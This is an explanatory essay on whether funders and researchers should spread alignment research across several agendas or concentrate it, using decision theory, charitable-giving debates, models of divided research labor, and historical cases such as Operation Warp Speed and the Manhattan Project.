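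- **Different exposure to the shock.** News that ruins one agenda must leave another usable. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* argues that, when developers combine techniques, research should often favor those whose failures are less correlated with the rest, even over more reliable ones. A funder running a search has a similar reason to accept a somewhat weaker agenda if it fails in different circumstances.
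- **Effort that divides well.** The figures above assume that half the money produces an equally good method. If splitting the budget adds more than 0.25 to the loss of whichever method developers use, the single agenda wins. A budget that is only just large enough to finish one method could otherwise produce two unfinished ones.
- **A choice after the news.** Developers must learn which method fits before they have to rely on it, and they must be willing to use it. Anthropic warns that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. The news would then come too late for a choice among methods to help.

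A funder can also respond to uncertainty without hedging. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends investments that are valuable in many scenarios, such as evaluation standards and monitoring infrastructure. It also advises funders to support research that reduces the uncertainty behind their decisions. In the example above, the funder would not need a second agenda if one method worked equally well at every point on the scale, or if a study revealed the true point before the funder had to commit the budget.

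Both draw on the same money as hedging and take time. The same work notes that some heads of leading AI companies forecast human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, and warns that many preparations may not be ready by then. A funder who cannot wait for better information has more reason to hedge, provided the agendas can produce usable methods in time.

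## Is the payoff from alignment research concave?

In 2022, AI safety researchers disagreed about whether their field should spread its effort across many approaches. Hendrycks and Woodside argued that it should. A single researcher can reasonably pick the approach with the highest expected value, because individuals gain from specializing. But if the whole field picks the same approach and it fails, the field fails too, which is the kind of risk investors avoid by holding a portfolio.

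Hendrycks and Woodside gave reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error, as an example of a bet that went badly. Some early safety researchers thought it the most promising route to advanced AI, and the field spent a very large share of its resources on it until shortly before 2022. Few people worked on the safety of other kinds of deep learning, which most of the machine learning community was pursuing and which turned out to be at least as promising. Hendrycks and Woodside thought an earlier start there might have been far better. The episode shows that a field can be wrong about which approach is most promising. It is weaker evidence for spreading research as insurance, since anyone who had judged deep learning's prospects correctly would have funded it even if they didn't value steadier results.

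Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, replied that the comparison with finance was mistaken. Investors accept a lower expected return to reduce variance, the spread of possible results around the average, but people who want to prevent a catastrophe should care only about how likely the catastrophe is. How to divide researchers then depends on what each person does best and on whether an extra researcher adds more or less than the one before. Nanda expected returns to increase at first, because research is very hard to do alone, and to diminish later. Nanda didn't know whether a field as small as AI safety had reached the point of diminishing returns, but still thought a varied portfolio was probably worthwhile because the field would learn from it.

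### With two outcomes, only the probability matters

A short calculation proves Nanda's point about variance. Suppose that AI either causes a catastrophe, which has a value of 0, or doesn't, which has a value of 1. Let *P* be the probability that a research plan leads to the good outcome, and let *u* be a utility function, which measures how much each outcome counts for the person choosing. The plan's expected utility is

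(1 − *P*) *u*(0) + *P* *u*(1) = *u*(0) + *P* [*u*(1) − *u*(0)].

For anyone who prefers safety to catastrophe, *u*(1) is greater than *u*(0), so the term in square brackets is positive. Only *P* differs between plans, so a plan with a 30% chance of success beats one with a 25% chance whether *u* is concave, linear or convex.

Concavity matters only when an intermediate result is possible, such as the half of the votes that each party sometimes won in the two-group election. If a field can only succeed or fail, concavity gives no reason to spread effort. Spreading may still be right, but only because it raises *P*, for instance when one success among several attempts is enough.

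The same holds for people who reject expected utility. *How should risk and ambiguity affect our charitable giving?* (Buchak 2023) describes risk-weighted expected utility, an alternative that lets people give bad outcomes more weight than their probability alone would. The calculation starts with the utility of the worst outcome, since a person is sure to get at least that. It then adds the gain in utility from each outcome to the next better one, weighted by a function *r* of the probability of doing at least that well.

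Buchak's example is a trip to the beach that is worth 2 in cold weather, 3 in warm weather and 6 in hot weather, with probabilities of 20%, 40% and 40%. Its expected utility is 4. A cautious person might square the probabilities, so that the 80% chance of getting at least 3 counts as 0.64 and the 40% chance of getting 6 counts as 0.16. The trip is then worth 2 + 0.64 × 1 + 0.16 × 3 = 3.12.

With two outcomes there is only one improvement, from catastrophe to safety, and the formula becomes

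*u*(0) + *r*(*P*) [*u*(1) − *u*(0)].

As long as *r* rises with probability, the plan with the higher *P* is still the better choice. Squaring 30% and 25%, for example, gives 0.09 and 0.0625, which are in the same order. A cautious person and a gambler would therefore choose the same research plan. They could disagree only if there were a third outcome, such as a future worse than extinction or a disaster from which people recover.

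### When nobody knows the odds

Both formulas need a value for *P*, and for a new agenda there may be no good way to estimate one. Many people dislike unknown odds more than known ones, which economists call ambiguity aversion. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with two urns of 100 balls. One holds 50 red and 50 black, and the other holds red and black in unknown proportions. An ambiguity-averse person may prefer to bet on the first urn, whichever color wins the prize.

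This attitude can favor spreading even when there are only two outcomes. Suppose that exactly one of two agendas is viable, but nobody knows the probability that it is the first. A viable agenda is certain to succeed if it gets the whole budget and succeeds with probability *h* if it gets half. If a funder backs only one agenda, the chance of success could be anything from 0 to 1. If the funder splits the budget, the chance is *h* whichever agenda is viable, so splitting raises the lowest possible chance of success from 0 to *h*.

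Buchak analyzes such choices with a rule that gives a weight α to an option's highest possible expected utility and 1 − α to its lowest. Backing one agenda then scores α, and splitting scores *h*. A very cautious funder, with α = 0, splits whenever *h* is above zero. A funder with α = 0.25 splits if *h* is above 0.25. A neutral funder, with α = 0.5, splits only if half the money gives more than half the chance of success, which requires diminishing returns to effort.

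The example depends on knowing that one of the agendas is viable. Buchak proves that, unless returns diminish, splitting helps an ambiguity-averse donor only if the unknown probabilities can't both be at their lowest at once. If both agendas might be hopeless, the lowest possible chance of success is zero however the funder divides the budget. Anthropic's pessimistic scenario, in which no alignment method works, is one such case.

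Greaves and colleagues have a deeper objection. In their example, Catalina can improve her country's welfare after an election only to the extent that she befriended the winning party beforehand. If she befriends both parties, she can do the same amount of good whoever wins. This removes the ambiguity about her own contribution, but not about how the country will fare. If she dislikes the second kind of ambiguity, she has a reason to befriend only the party that would govern worse without her, because her help would then come when the country needs it most. The two-agenda example avoids this objection because catastrophe follows in either case if the research fails. If the world would be fairly safe anyway in one case, a cautious funder should favor the agenda that works in the more dangerous case.

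### The dispute over splitting charitable gifts

Philosophers and economists had already argued about a similar choice in charitable giving. In a 1997 *Slate* article, Steven Landsburg argued for giving to only one charity. If a charity is the best place for a donor's first dollar, it is normally still the best place for the next, because a small gift hardly changes what the charity needs. *Philanthropic diversification*, an encyclopedia-style entry, notes that a very large gift, or a gift to a very small charity, can be an exception because it can use up the best opportunities.

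Buchak defends splitting for people who are cautious about risk. In her example, a donor has $200 for two charities, and each $100 does either 1 or 2 units of good, depending on how effective the charity is. Suppose each charity has an even chance of being the effective kind and the donor squares probabilities, as in the beach example.

| | Good done | Average | Risk-weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|
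| All to one charity | 2 or 4, equally likely | 3 | 2.5 |
| Split, charities independent | 2 (25%), 3 (50%) or 4 (25%) | 3 | 2.625 |
| Split, exactly one is effective | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Splitting never changes the average result, but it makes the result steadier, and it helps most when one charity does well exactly when the other does badly. Buchak suggests that research on Alzheimer's disease or cancer might work this way, because different programs depend on different theories of what causes the disease. The donor can benefit from this only because a middling amount of good is possible. For research projects that either find a cure or find nothing, Buchak points to diminishing returns to effort, which are a reason to split even for a donor who isn't cautious.

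*Should we give to more than one charity?* (Snowden 2019) rejects the appeal to caution, arguing that people may be cautious with their own welfare but should maximize expected welfare when they choose for others. In a supporting thought experiment, a donor can either take a 60% chance of helping two people, and otherwise help nobody, or toss a coin to decide which one of them to help. Each person has a 60% chance of getting help under the first option and a 50% chance under the second, so both would want the donor to choose the first. A sufficiently cautious donor would still choose the second, because it guarantees that one person gets help.

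Snowden argues that there can be good reasons to split donations that are consistent with maximizing expected welfare, but that the most persuasive ones apply more to large grantmakers than to ordinary donors. That leaves room for diversification in alignment, where one large grant can change the size of a whole research agenda.

Buchak replies that somebody's attitude to risk has to guide the choice, whether the donor's own, that of the people the donor wants to help, or one that morality requires of everyone. Since many people are cautious, she expects several of these answers to lead to caution. In a July talk, Buchak (2026) argued that taking a risk on another person's behalf is closely connected to distributing benefits and burdens among people. Someone who gives priority to the worst-off might then have reason to give extra weight to the worst outcomes too. The disagreement is unresolved,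 but it matters for alignment only if there are more than two outcomes.

Greaves and colleagues accept that donors can be cautious but ask what they are being cautious about. Suppose Rio and Renzo each choose between a safe project, which saves two lives but does a little harm, and a risky one, which saves either four lives or none. If both choose the risky project, exactly one of them will succeed. Each wants to be fairly sure of making a difference, so each chooses the safe project, and together they save four lives and do a little harm twice. If both had chosen the risky project, they would have saved four lives for certain and done no harm.

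Research teams can be in the same position. A field whose teams all take large risks may still be fairly certain to produce a good result, provided the teams fail under different conditions. A funder who demands a reliable result from every grant could therefore make the field worse. *Better difference-making views* adds that caution about one's own contribution tends to favor doing nothing, because almost any action might backfire. It also describes versions of the view that are meant to avoid this problem.

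Many donors split their gifts for other reasons. The economist Clair Null asked about 200 donors to divide a gift between a charity they already supported and several international development charities, with larger matching funds for some charities than for others. Most gave to several development charities with similar missions, and so gave up matching funds equal to 25% of their gifts. About two-thirds of those who split did so for the personal satisfaction of giving, and the rest because they disliked risk. If grantmakers are anything like these donors, a varied portfolio is not good evidence that anyone has calculated the benefits of variety.

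### Degrees of success

The two-outcome proof fails if safety comes in degrees, and there are good reasons to think it does. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) criticizes the rule that people who care about the long-term future should simply maximize the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. It separates two effects of any action *x*. Let *P* be the chance of avoiding catastrophe and *K* the average value of the future if people do avoid it, and let *b* stand for doing nothing. If a catastrophe has a value of 0, the action changes expected value by

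(*P*ₓ − *P*ᵦ) *K*ᵦ + *P*ₓ (*K*ₓ − *K*ᵦ).

The first term is the gain from making catastrophe less likely, and the second is the gain from making the surviving world better. Suppose a world government would lower the risk of extinction by bioterrorism from 1% to 0% but make the future 5% less valuable. The first term is 0.01 and the second is −0.05, so the government does more harm than good even though it maximizes the chance of survival.

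For alignment research, the proof therefore works only if every successful plan leads to an equally good future. Some philosophers think this is roughly true, because any civilization that gets far enough will move toward the best kind of society. But *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that a dictator with permanent power could create a society anywhere between the worst and the best possible, and might know what is good without caring about it.

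The payoff is concave only if success comes in degrees and the early gains are worth more than the later ones. The second condition is plausible when research limits the damage from a failure. Turning a disaster that would kill everyone into one from which society could recover is probably worth more than turning a recoverable disaster into a minor accident. A method that reliably does the first could then be better than a 50% chance of a perfect method and a 50% chance of no method at all.

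Separate dangers can have a similar effect. If society could survive either of two AI disasters but not both, preventing the first is worth more than then preventing the second. But if either would be fatal, preventing only one may achieve very little. Hendrycks and Woodside thought many factors in safety multiply in this way, so neglecting one can waste the effort spent on the others. Suppose two independent dangers each have a 50% chance of ending civilization, and we can use a budget to either remove one or halve both. Removing one leaves a 50% chance of survival, while halving both leaves 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56%. Splitting the budget is better here because it gives a higher chance of survival, even without a concave payoff.

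*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) treats safety and alignment as capabilities of AI systems like any others, and points out that they matter more as the stakes rise. Capabilities improve gradually, but each improvement may be worth more than the last. A system might take 100 actions, any one of which could cause a catastrophe if it goes wrong. If each action is safe 90% of the time, the system has almost no chance of getting through all 100 safely. At 99% the chance is 37%, and at 99.9% it is 90%. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds more safety than going from 90% to 99%, so the payoff is convex.

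Extreme concavity can also leave only the probability of catastrophe to matter. If the value of the future has an upper limit, each improvement must eventually be worth less than the one before. But if the limit is so low that nearly every surviving civilization comes close to it, the possible futures again fall into two groups, catastrophes and near-perfect worlds.

The payoff is therefore most likely to be concave for harms that people can survive and gradually reduce. It may be close to the two-outcome case for a permanent loss of control to AI, the danger that motivates much alignment research.

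### A concave payoff can favor concentration

A concave payoff doesn't always favor spreading. Buchak gives the example of two charities that distribute vitamins. One charity's vitamins protect against a disease that may be present, and the other's improve the lives of people who are already healthy. A cautious donor should give everything to the first, because it does good when things would otherwise go badly.

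Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard. Without further research, safety will reach 0.6 if it is easy and 0.1 if it is hard. A research budget can raise safety by 0.2 in one case or by 0.1 in both. The value of safety is its square root.

| Research funded | Safety in the easy world | Safety in the hard world | Average safety | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only for the easy world | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.605 |
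| Half for each | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.642 |
| Only for the hard world | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.661 |

The best insurance is to spend everything on the hard world. Splitting the spending between the two worlds would be best only if they started out about equally safe.

Other funders' choices matter for the same reason. Buchak notes that if other people already give at least $200 more to the first charity than to the second, a cautious donor with $200 should give it all to the second. By the same logic, a small foundation that wants a diverse field may do best to put its whole budget into one neglected agenda.

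### Methods that help only when they are complete

Nanda replied that alignment work might reduce the risk of extinction only once it is fully mature. The payoff would then have a threshold, and progress that fell short of it would be worth little or nothing. If reaching that threshold is very hard, Nanda argued, the field should put everything into the path most likely to lead to human-level AI.

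*How hard a problem is alignment?* also treats alignment as a job to finish before superintelligent AI arrives. It estimates that researchers have done about 10% to 20% of the work and are not on track to finish in time, and it recommends more than doubling the field's growth rate. A field that is short of time has a strong reason not to start several methods if an unfinished one offers no protection. That reason is much weaker if unfinished methods offer some protection, as the defenses against recoverable disasters might.

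Thresholds also make it hard to tell which work to fund. Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, criticize charity evaluators for assuming that the next dollar will do about as much good as the last. They imagine a farmer who needs two workers to lift a lump of hardened magma. The first worker achieves nothing alone, so the second appears to achieve everything, although both are necessary. A farmer who judged by the first worker's results would never hire the second.

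Côté and Steuwer's real example is footbinding in China, which lasted for a thousand years and then ended within a generation, once a large enough minority of families had stopped. A campaign against it might have looked useless until shortly before it succeeded. A funder could likewise give up on a young agenda because its first few researchers found nothing, even though a full team might have produced a method. Côté and Steuwer recommend comparing whole teams of different sizes instead of single additions, but they concede that donors seldom have enough information to do this precisely.

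The farmer faces increasing returns to effort, where each additional worker adds more than the last. Increasing returns, like diminishing returns, concern how much progress researchers make, not how much that progress is worth. So returns to effort can determine whether research should spread across approaches even when there are only two outcomes and concavity is irrelevant.

A field may do better to concentrate on one agenda while it is small and spread out once it has grown. Suppose each agenda has a 2% chance of success with 5 researchers, 20% with 10 and 30% with 20, and that agendas succeed independently. A field of 10 people should work on one agenda, which gives a 20% chance of success, because splitting into two teams of 5 gives only about a 4% chance that at least one succeeds. A field of 20 should split across two agendas, because two teams of 10 have a 36% chance of at least one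 success, compared with 30% for one team of 20.

Returns to effort are easier to measure in other kinds of philanthropy. According to a comment on *Against much financial risk tolerance*, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy estimated that, for the top charities recommended by the charity evaluator GiveWell, each 10% increase in yearly spending lowered the good done by a further dollar by about 3.8%. At that rate, doubling the spending would lower it by only about 23%, so another charity would have to be nearly as good as the best one before diminishing returns made it the better choice. The estimate comes from programs such as malaria prevention, where evaluators can count the deaths prevented. Alignment researchers have no such count, and, as Hendrycks and Woodside point out, nobody could learn from an existential catastrophe after it happened.

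## Why would spreading help if only one approach has to work?

If the only outcomes are success and failure, spreading research makes sense only if it makes success more likely. It can do so under a best-of payoff, which depends only on the most successful project, because the field then fails only if every agenda fails.

Suppose one agenda succeeds with probability *p*₁ and another with probability *p*₂. Adding the two probabilities counts the cases in which both succeed twice, so we have to subtract those cases once:

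*P*(at least one succeeds) = *p*₁ + *p*₂ − *P*(both succeed).

If *p*₁ is 0.5 and *p*₂ is 0.3, the answer still depends on how often both agendas succeed. Their successes exclude each other if, for example, one agenda works only on AI that resembles today's language models and the other works only on AI that doesn't. They are independent if learning that one agenda succeeded would not change anyone's estimate of the other's chances. They are nested if the second agenda works only where the first does, perhaps because it needs the same conditions and one more.

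| How the successes are related | Both succeed | At least one succeeds | Gain from the second agenda |
|---|---|---|---|
| They exclude each other | 0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| They are independent | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| They are nested | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 |

Adding a second agenda raises the chance that at least one succeeds by the probability that the second succeeds and the first fails. This can be far below the second agenda's own chance of success. A second agenda with a 40% chance adds nothing if it succeeds only where the first one does. One with a 10% chance would help more if it succeeded only where the first one fails, because it would add the full 10 percentage points.

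### Dividing a fixed number of researchers

The table assumes that the second agenda takes nothing away from the first, but both may need the same researchers. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagines a community of chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray photographs to rule out structures, or they can guess and build models out of toy parts. Everyone agrees that a chemist is more likely to succeed with X-rays, so everyone uses X-rays. But only model building can reveal this molecule's structure, so they never find it.

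Each chemist has made a sensible choice, considered alone. The community would still do better with a few model builders, because one more person on a crowded method adds little. In Kitcher's simplest version, *n* people working on a method succeed with probability *p*(1 − *e*^(−*kn*)). Here *p* is the method's chance of success with unlimited people, and *k* measures how quickly it responds to more of them. To keep the algebra simple, the model also assumes that the two methods can't both succeed. If *N* people are available, the best number to put on the more promising method is

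*n* = (*kN* + ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂) / 2*k*.

At that point, the last person on each method adds equally to the chance of success. The field should divide its people between the methods whenever ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂ is less than *kN*. This is more likely when the field is large, the methods respond quickly to extra people, or their prospects are similar.

If a field has 20 researchers, with *p*₁ = 0.5, *p*₂ = 0.3 and *k* = 0.1, putting them all on the better method gives a 43% chance of success. The formula gives *n* = 12.6, and with 13 people on the better method and 7 on the other, the chance rises to 51%. A field of only five people should put all of them on the better method. The gain also depends heavily on the assumption that at most one method can work. If the methods are independent, the best division is 14 and 6, which raises the chance only from 43% to 46%.

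For methods that need a minimum number of people, Kitcher uses a curve that rises slowly, then quickly, and levels off once a method has all the people it can use. If each of two methods can use less than half the field, both should get everyone they can use. If each could use the whole field or more, everyone should work on the better one. Between these cases, some people should work on the other method, even though the better one could use them.

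A community can even gain when some members work on a theory that nearly everyone thinks is false. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force was strong enough to move continents. A few geologists, most notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift anyway. Kitcher thinks geology was better off than if everyone had dropped the theory, even if du Toit's choice was unreasonable given the evidence at the time.

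The same paper gives a condition for dividing a field between two incompatible theories, one of which is true. Let *q*₁ and *q*₂ be their probabilities. If everyone works on the true theory, the community gains *u*₁, and if everyone works on the false one, it loses the same amount. If people work on both and settle the question, the community gains a smaller amount, *u*₂. Finally, let *p* be the chance that the true theory overcomes its current problems when enough people work on it. If the field is large enough to give both theories a full trial, dividing is better when

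*p u*₂ > (*q*₁ − *q*₂) *u*₁.

Suppose *u*₁ is 10, *u*₂ is 6 and *p* is 0.5, so the left side is 3. If the theories have probabilities of 55% and 45%, the right side is 1 and the field should divide between them. If the probabilities are 90% and 10%, the right side is 8 and everyone should work on the more probable theory.

These calculations take the list of theories as given. *A Unified Model of the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2014) points out that inventing a new theory draws on the same labor as developing an old one. A field that assigned all its people to existing agendas would never create a new one, however well it divided them.

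### Recognizing a success

Kitcher assumes that people can tell whether an answer is correct. This matters for the two earlier agendas, which have chances of 0.5 and 0.3 and cannot both succeed. If both always deliver a method that looks sound, and no test can show which one really works, developers can do no better than adopt the more promising method. Their chance of success is then 0.5, the same as without the second agenda. A perfect test would raise it to 0.8.

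If the test is imperfect, having more agendas also makes it more likely that an unsafe method will pass, because developers will test more methods. A funder who wants the benefits of a broad search may therefore have to spend part of the budget on better ways to evaluate the results.

### Several at once or one after another

A funder can also try one agenda at a time and move on when it fails, instead of funding several at once. Economists at RAND, a research organization that advised the US Air Force, studied this choice in the 1950s. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) found that the case for parallel projects was clearest when the Air Force wanted a large technical advance, nobody knew which design was best, and prototypes cost little compared with the whole system.

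*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) retells and extends an example from Nelson's 1961 article, in which a new fighter aircraft is being developed. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. Tests then show whether the design is good or poor. A good design will take another $50 million and 20 months to finish, while a poor one will take $100 million and 50 months. Each design has a 40% chance of being good.

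| Strategy | Expected cost | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90 million | 58 months |
| Two at once | $88 million | 50.8 months |
| Three at once | $90.8 million | 46.5 months |
| Up to three, one after another | $80.4 million | 65.7 months |

Building two prototypes at once is cheaper and faster than building one, because the second raises the chance of finding a good design from 40% to 64% for only $10 million. If each month of delay costs another $1 million, building three at once is best. Nelson didn't consider building prototypes in sequence, which Scherer shows is the cheapest strategy in the table but also the slowest. Building two at once is better than building them in sequence only if a month of delay costs more than about $0.5 million.

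Every aircraft in this example eventually works, so parallel work saves time or money without making success more likely. When projects can fail completely, a funder can combine the two strategies by starting with a small batch and adding more only if the whole batch fails. Scherer gives an example in which each project has a 5% chance of success and the funder wants a 95% chance that at least one succeeds. The cheapest plan over six periods starts with 6 projects and continues, if necessary, with 7, 8, 10, 12 and 17. In separate calculations, spreading the trials over two periods instead of one raised profits substantially, but a third and fourth period added little.

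Whether to run projects in sequence or together also depends on what researchers can learn along the way. Working in sequence makes more sense if a failed project shows them how to improve the next one, while running projects together makes more sense if teams can help each other as they work.

Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, solved the related problem of which project to try first when a searcher tries them one at a time and uses only the best result. In the paper's example, a company wants a cheaper way to make a product. Project alpha costs 15, takes one period and will save either 100 or 55, with equal probability. Project omega costs 20, takes two periods and has a 20% chance of saving 240; otherwise it saves nothing. The interest rate is 10% per period.

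The company should start with omega, even though omega alone is worth only 19.7 and alpha alone is worth 55.5. Starting with omega is worth 56.3, compared with 55.9 for starting with alpha. The company doesn't have to pay for alpha if omega succeeds, and can still turn to it if omega fails.

The general solution gives each project a reservation price, which is the guaranteed reward that would make the searcher indifferent between accepting it and trying the project. If there are no delays, the reservation price *z* of a project with cost *c* and uncertain reward *x* satisfies

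*c* = *E*[max(*x* − *z*, 0)].

The right side is the average amount by which the project would improve on the guaranteed reward, counting worse results as no improvement. With interest included, the price is about 58 for omega and 56 for alpha. Weitzman proves that the searcher should next try the remaining project with the highest price, and stop once the best result so far is above every remaining price. He calls this Pandora's Rule because he describes the projects as closed boxes. The searcher can fall back on other projects, so it doesn't matter how bad a project's bad results are, which is why risky projects often come first. If every project would bring the same reward, the searcher should start with the one with the highest chance of success per dollar.

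Starting with a long shot makes sense only if there is time to try something else. If the company could research just one project, it should choose alpha. Weitzman also notes that his model leaves out parallel work, deadlines and correlated rewards, among other things, and all three may matter for alignment. Suppose two agendas each need five years and powerful AI will arrive in five. A funder who tries them in turn will have time for only one. If the agendas have independent 50% and 30% chances of success, that funder has at most a 50% chance of success, while a funder who can fully staff both at once has a 65% chance.

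A funder who runs several agendas at once can still reconsider them as evidence arrives. *Sequential R&D strategy for synfuels*, by Weitzman, Newey and Rabin, criticizes a "crash program" mentality in large government research and recommends treating funding as a series of decisions. DuPont narrowed its search this way in the 1930s. According to Scherer, the company made 81 compounds in the research that led to nylon and took five into further experiments.

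### When exactly one approach can work

The failure of one project can be evidence that another will work. *Managing Multiple Research Projects* (Francetich, 2014) gives the example of a laboratory with two possible treatments for a disease. One will work if a virus causes the disease and the other if bacteria do. The laboratory can study either treatment, both or neither, and it pays a constant cost for each one it studies. Only the right treatment produces successes, which arrive at random at a known average rate.

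Suppose the laboratory first gives the virus theory a probability π and studies only that treatment. If it has had no success after a time *t*, the probability falls to

π*e*^(−λ*t*) / (π*e*^(−λ*t*) + 1 − π),

where λ is the average number of successes per year from the right treatment. If π is 80% and λ is 1, the probability reaches 50% after about 17 months.

If research is cheap or successes would come quickly, a laboratory that is very unsure which treatment is right should study both from the start. One that is confident enough should begin with its favorite and add the other if the favorite keeps failing. Francetich shows that it should never drop one for the other, because it adds the second while still unsure which is right. But if research is expensive and the laboratory is impatient, it should never study both at once. After enough failures, it should give up altogether, because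 it is then too unsure about either treatment to justify the cost.

Studying both treatments is less informative if the laboratory can't tell which one produced a success. In that case, a laboratory that starts with one treatment should study only that one for longer.

In alignment research, nobody can be sure that either of two agendas will work, so the failure of one may raise or lower the other's chance of success. Suppose the two agendas again have a 50% and a 30% chance of working, and the first has definitely failed. The second now has a 60% chance if at most one of them could work, a 30% chance if their successes are independent, and no chance if it could work only when the first did. A funder therefore needs to know why the first agenda failed before moving everyone to the second.

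### Vaccines and uranium

In May 2020, the US government started Operation Warp Speed to speed up the development and production of COVID-19 vaccines. It backed six main candidates of three types. Moderna and Pfizer–BioNTech used messenger RNA, which gives the body's cells instructions for making a viral protein. AstraZeneca and Janssen used a harmless virus to carry the instructions, while Novavax and Sanofi–GSK injected the protein itself. The government supported Pfizer mainly by ordering doses in advance.

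The three types progressed at different speeds. US regulators authorized both messenger RNA vaccines in December 2020 and Janssen's vaccine in February 2021, but not Novavax's until July 2022. Sanofi and GSK had to change their formula after it produced a weak immune response in older adults, and AstraZeneca's vaccine never received US authorization. If the government had backed only protein vaccines, Americans might have waited much longer for their first doses.

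All six candidates, however, trained the immune system to recognize the same target, the spike protein that the virus uses to enter cells. Earlier research on related viruses supported this choice, but if it had been wrong, all six could have failed together. Using several vaccine technologies spread the risk that one of them would fail, but not the risk that the target would change. When the Omicron variant appeared in late 2021 with more than 30 changes in its spike protein, vaccines based on the original spike became much less effective at preventing infection, whichever technology they used.

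The other case is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. A uranium bomb needs uranium-235, which makes up only 0.72% of natural uranium and is very hard to separate from the rest. By 1941, scientists had identified seven ways to separate it (Lenfle 2011, *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*). In May 1942, James Conant, one of the project's leaders, warned that discarding some methods early might mean "betting on the slower horse unconsciously". Scherer reports that officials initially supported five ways of producing material for a bomb, each expected to cost about $100 million. Their apparent ranking changed several times between 1940 and 1943.

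By the spring of 1944, neither of the two main separation methods, electromagnetic separation and gaseous diffusion, was enriching uranium enough. In June, Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, suggested adding thermal diffusion, which the project had earlier passed over as less promising. A thermal diffusion plant would enrich uranium slightly and supply it to the other plants. In February 1945, planners concluded that it was best to send uranium through thermal diffusion, then gaseous diffusion and finally electromagnetic separation.

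The uranium methods therefore started as competitors and ended as stages of one process. The at-least-one formula can't represent this, because it treats each method as a separate success or failure. Lenfle concludes that managers of parallel projects can combine approaches or add new ones as well as choose among them. A funder who closes an agenda because it can't solve the whole problem might lose a solution to part of it.

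The formula fits the bomb designs better. Los Alamos gave priority to a gun that would fire one piece of nuclear material into another. As a backup, a small group worked on implosion, in which explosives crush a plutonium core from all sides. In April 1944, the first plutonium from a reactor turned out to undergo spontaneous fission five times as often as earlier samples. The chain reaction would start before the two pieces met, so a plutonium gun would not work. Oppenheimer reorganized the laboratory around implosion, and the design worked in a test in July 1945. The backup was useful because the flaw that ruled out the gun didn't rule out implosion, and because the small group had already produced important results.

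Both programs are famous partly because they succeeded, so we can't infer from them how often parallel programs succeed. Parallel efforts can also fail, as large trials of several different HIV vaccine designs did. Scherer notes that there is no systematic evidence on how widely organizations use parallel strategies. We also don't know whether a concentrated program would have done as well in either case, since nobody ran one.

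Money was also unusually plentiful. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted to build both plants whenever the choice was between a good method and a promising one, because "time was more important than money". Since the project could afford both, we can learn little from it about how to divide a small budget.

Finally, researchers in both programs could tell when an approach had worked. Vaccine researchers counted infections in trials, and the test in July 1945 clearly showed that the bomb worked. Alignment researchers may have no comparable test.

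## Would independent research groups spread out by themselves?

The US government could diversify its vaccine projects because it funded all of them. Alignment research has many funders and employers, and its groups mostly choose their own projects. In *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, Dasgupta and Maskin (1987) concluded that competing teams without a coordinator would choose projects that were too similar.

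### Two teams and one prize

In their model, two research teams each choose a project from a range numbered 0 to 1. Projects in the middle are conventional, while those nearer either end are more unusual and cost more. The closer the two projects are, the more correlated their results. Society uses only the better result. The team that produces it receives the result's full value to society, and the other team gets nothing.

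A simple example shows the problem. Two teams work on the same project, which succeeds with probability 0.3. They succeed or fail together and share the credit, so each expects 0.15. One of them could move to an independent project with a 0.17 chance of success. It would get all the credit if it succeeded alone and half if both teams succeeded:

0.17 × 0.7 + ½ × 0.17 × 0.3 = 0.1445.

This is slightly less than 0.15, so the team stays put, although its move would greatly improve the chance that somebody succeeds.

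| | Both on the same project | One team moves |
|---|---|---|
| Expected credit of the team that could move | 0.15 | 0.1445 |
| Expected credit of the other team | 0.15 | 0.2745 |
| Chance that at least one team succeeds | 0.3 | 0.419 |

All the benefit of moving goes to the other team, which no longer shares the credit when it succeeds and the mover fails. Dasgupta and Maskin give the same reason in their model. A team that moves away from its rival makes the rival more likely to succeed when the team itself fails, which benefits society but brings the team no reward. In the example, society gains if the team moves to any independent project with some chance of success, but the team gains only if that chance is above about 0.176.

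For projects whose outcomes vary in quality, Proposition 2 states that competing teams choose projects that are too highly correlated. It assumes that there are always two teams, that they are indifferent to risk, and that each knows the other's costs and rewards. It also assumes that costs rise faster and faster as a project becomes more unusual, and that the correlation between projects falls in a regular way as they become less similar.

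The same conclusion holds for projects that either succeed or fail (Proposition 3), assuming all projects cost the same and unusual ones are less likely to succeed. It no longer requires the winner to receive the full social value of a success, and it allows teams to dislike risk. It still requires that succeeding alone be worth more to a team than succeeding alongside its rival.

Both propositions compare arrangements in which the two teams are equally far from the middle. Without the assumptions about costs, they show only that society would gain if the teams moved slightly further apart. Some very different arrangement might be better still.

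Dasgupta and Maskin also note that, as an exception, society should run only one project if returns to scale increase strongly enough. In the example, if working together raised the shared project's chance of success from 0.3 to 0.45, it would be better for society if both teams stayed on it, because splitting up gives only a 0.419 chance.

### The cost of being different

Teams in these models crowd together for reasons other than a liking for similarity. Bhattacharya and Mookherjee (1986), in *Portfolio Choice in Research and Development*, studied firms that compete for a patent and choose how risky their research is or how closely it resembles a rival's. They found that neither society nor the firms prefer correlation for its own sake.

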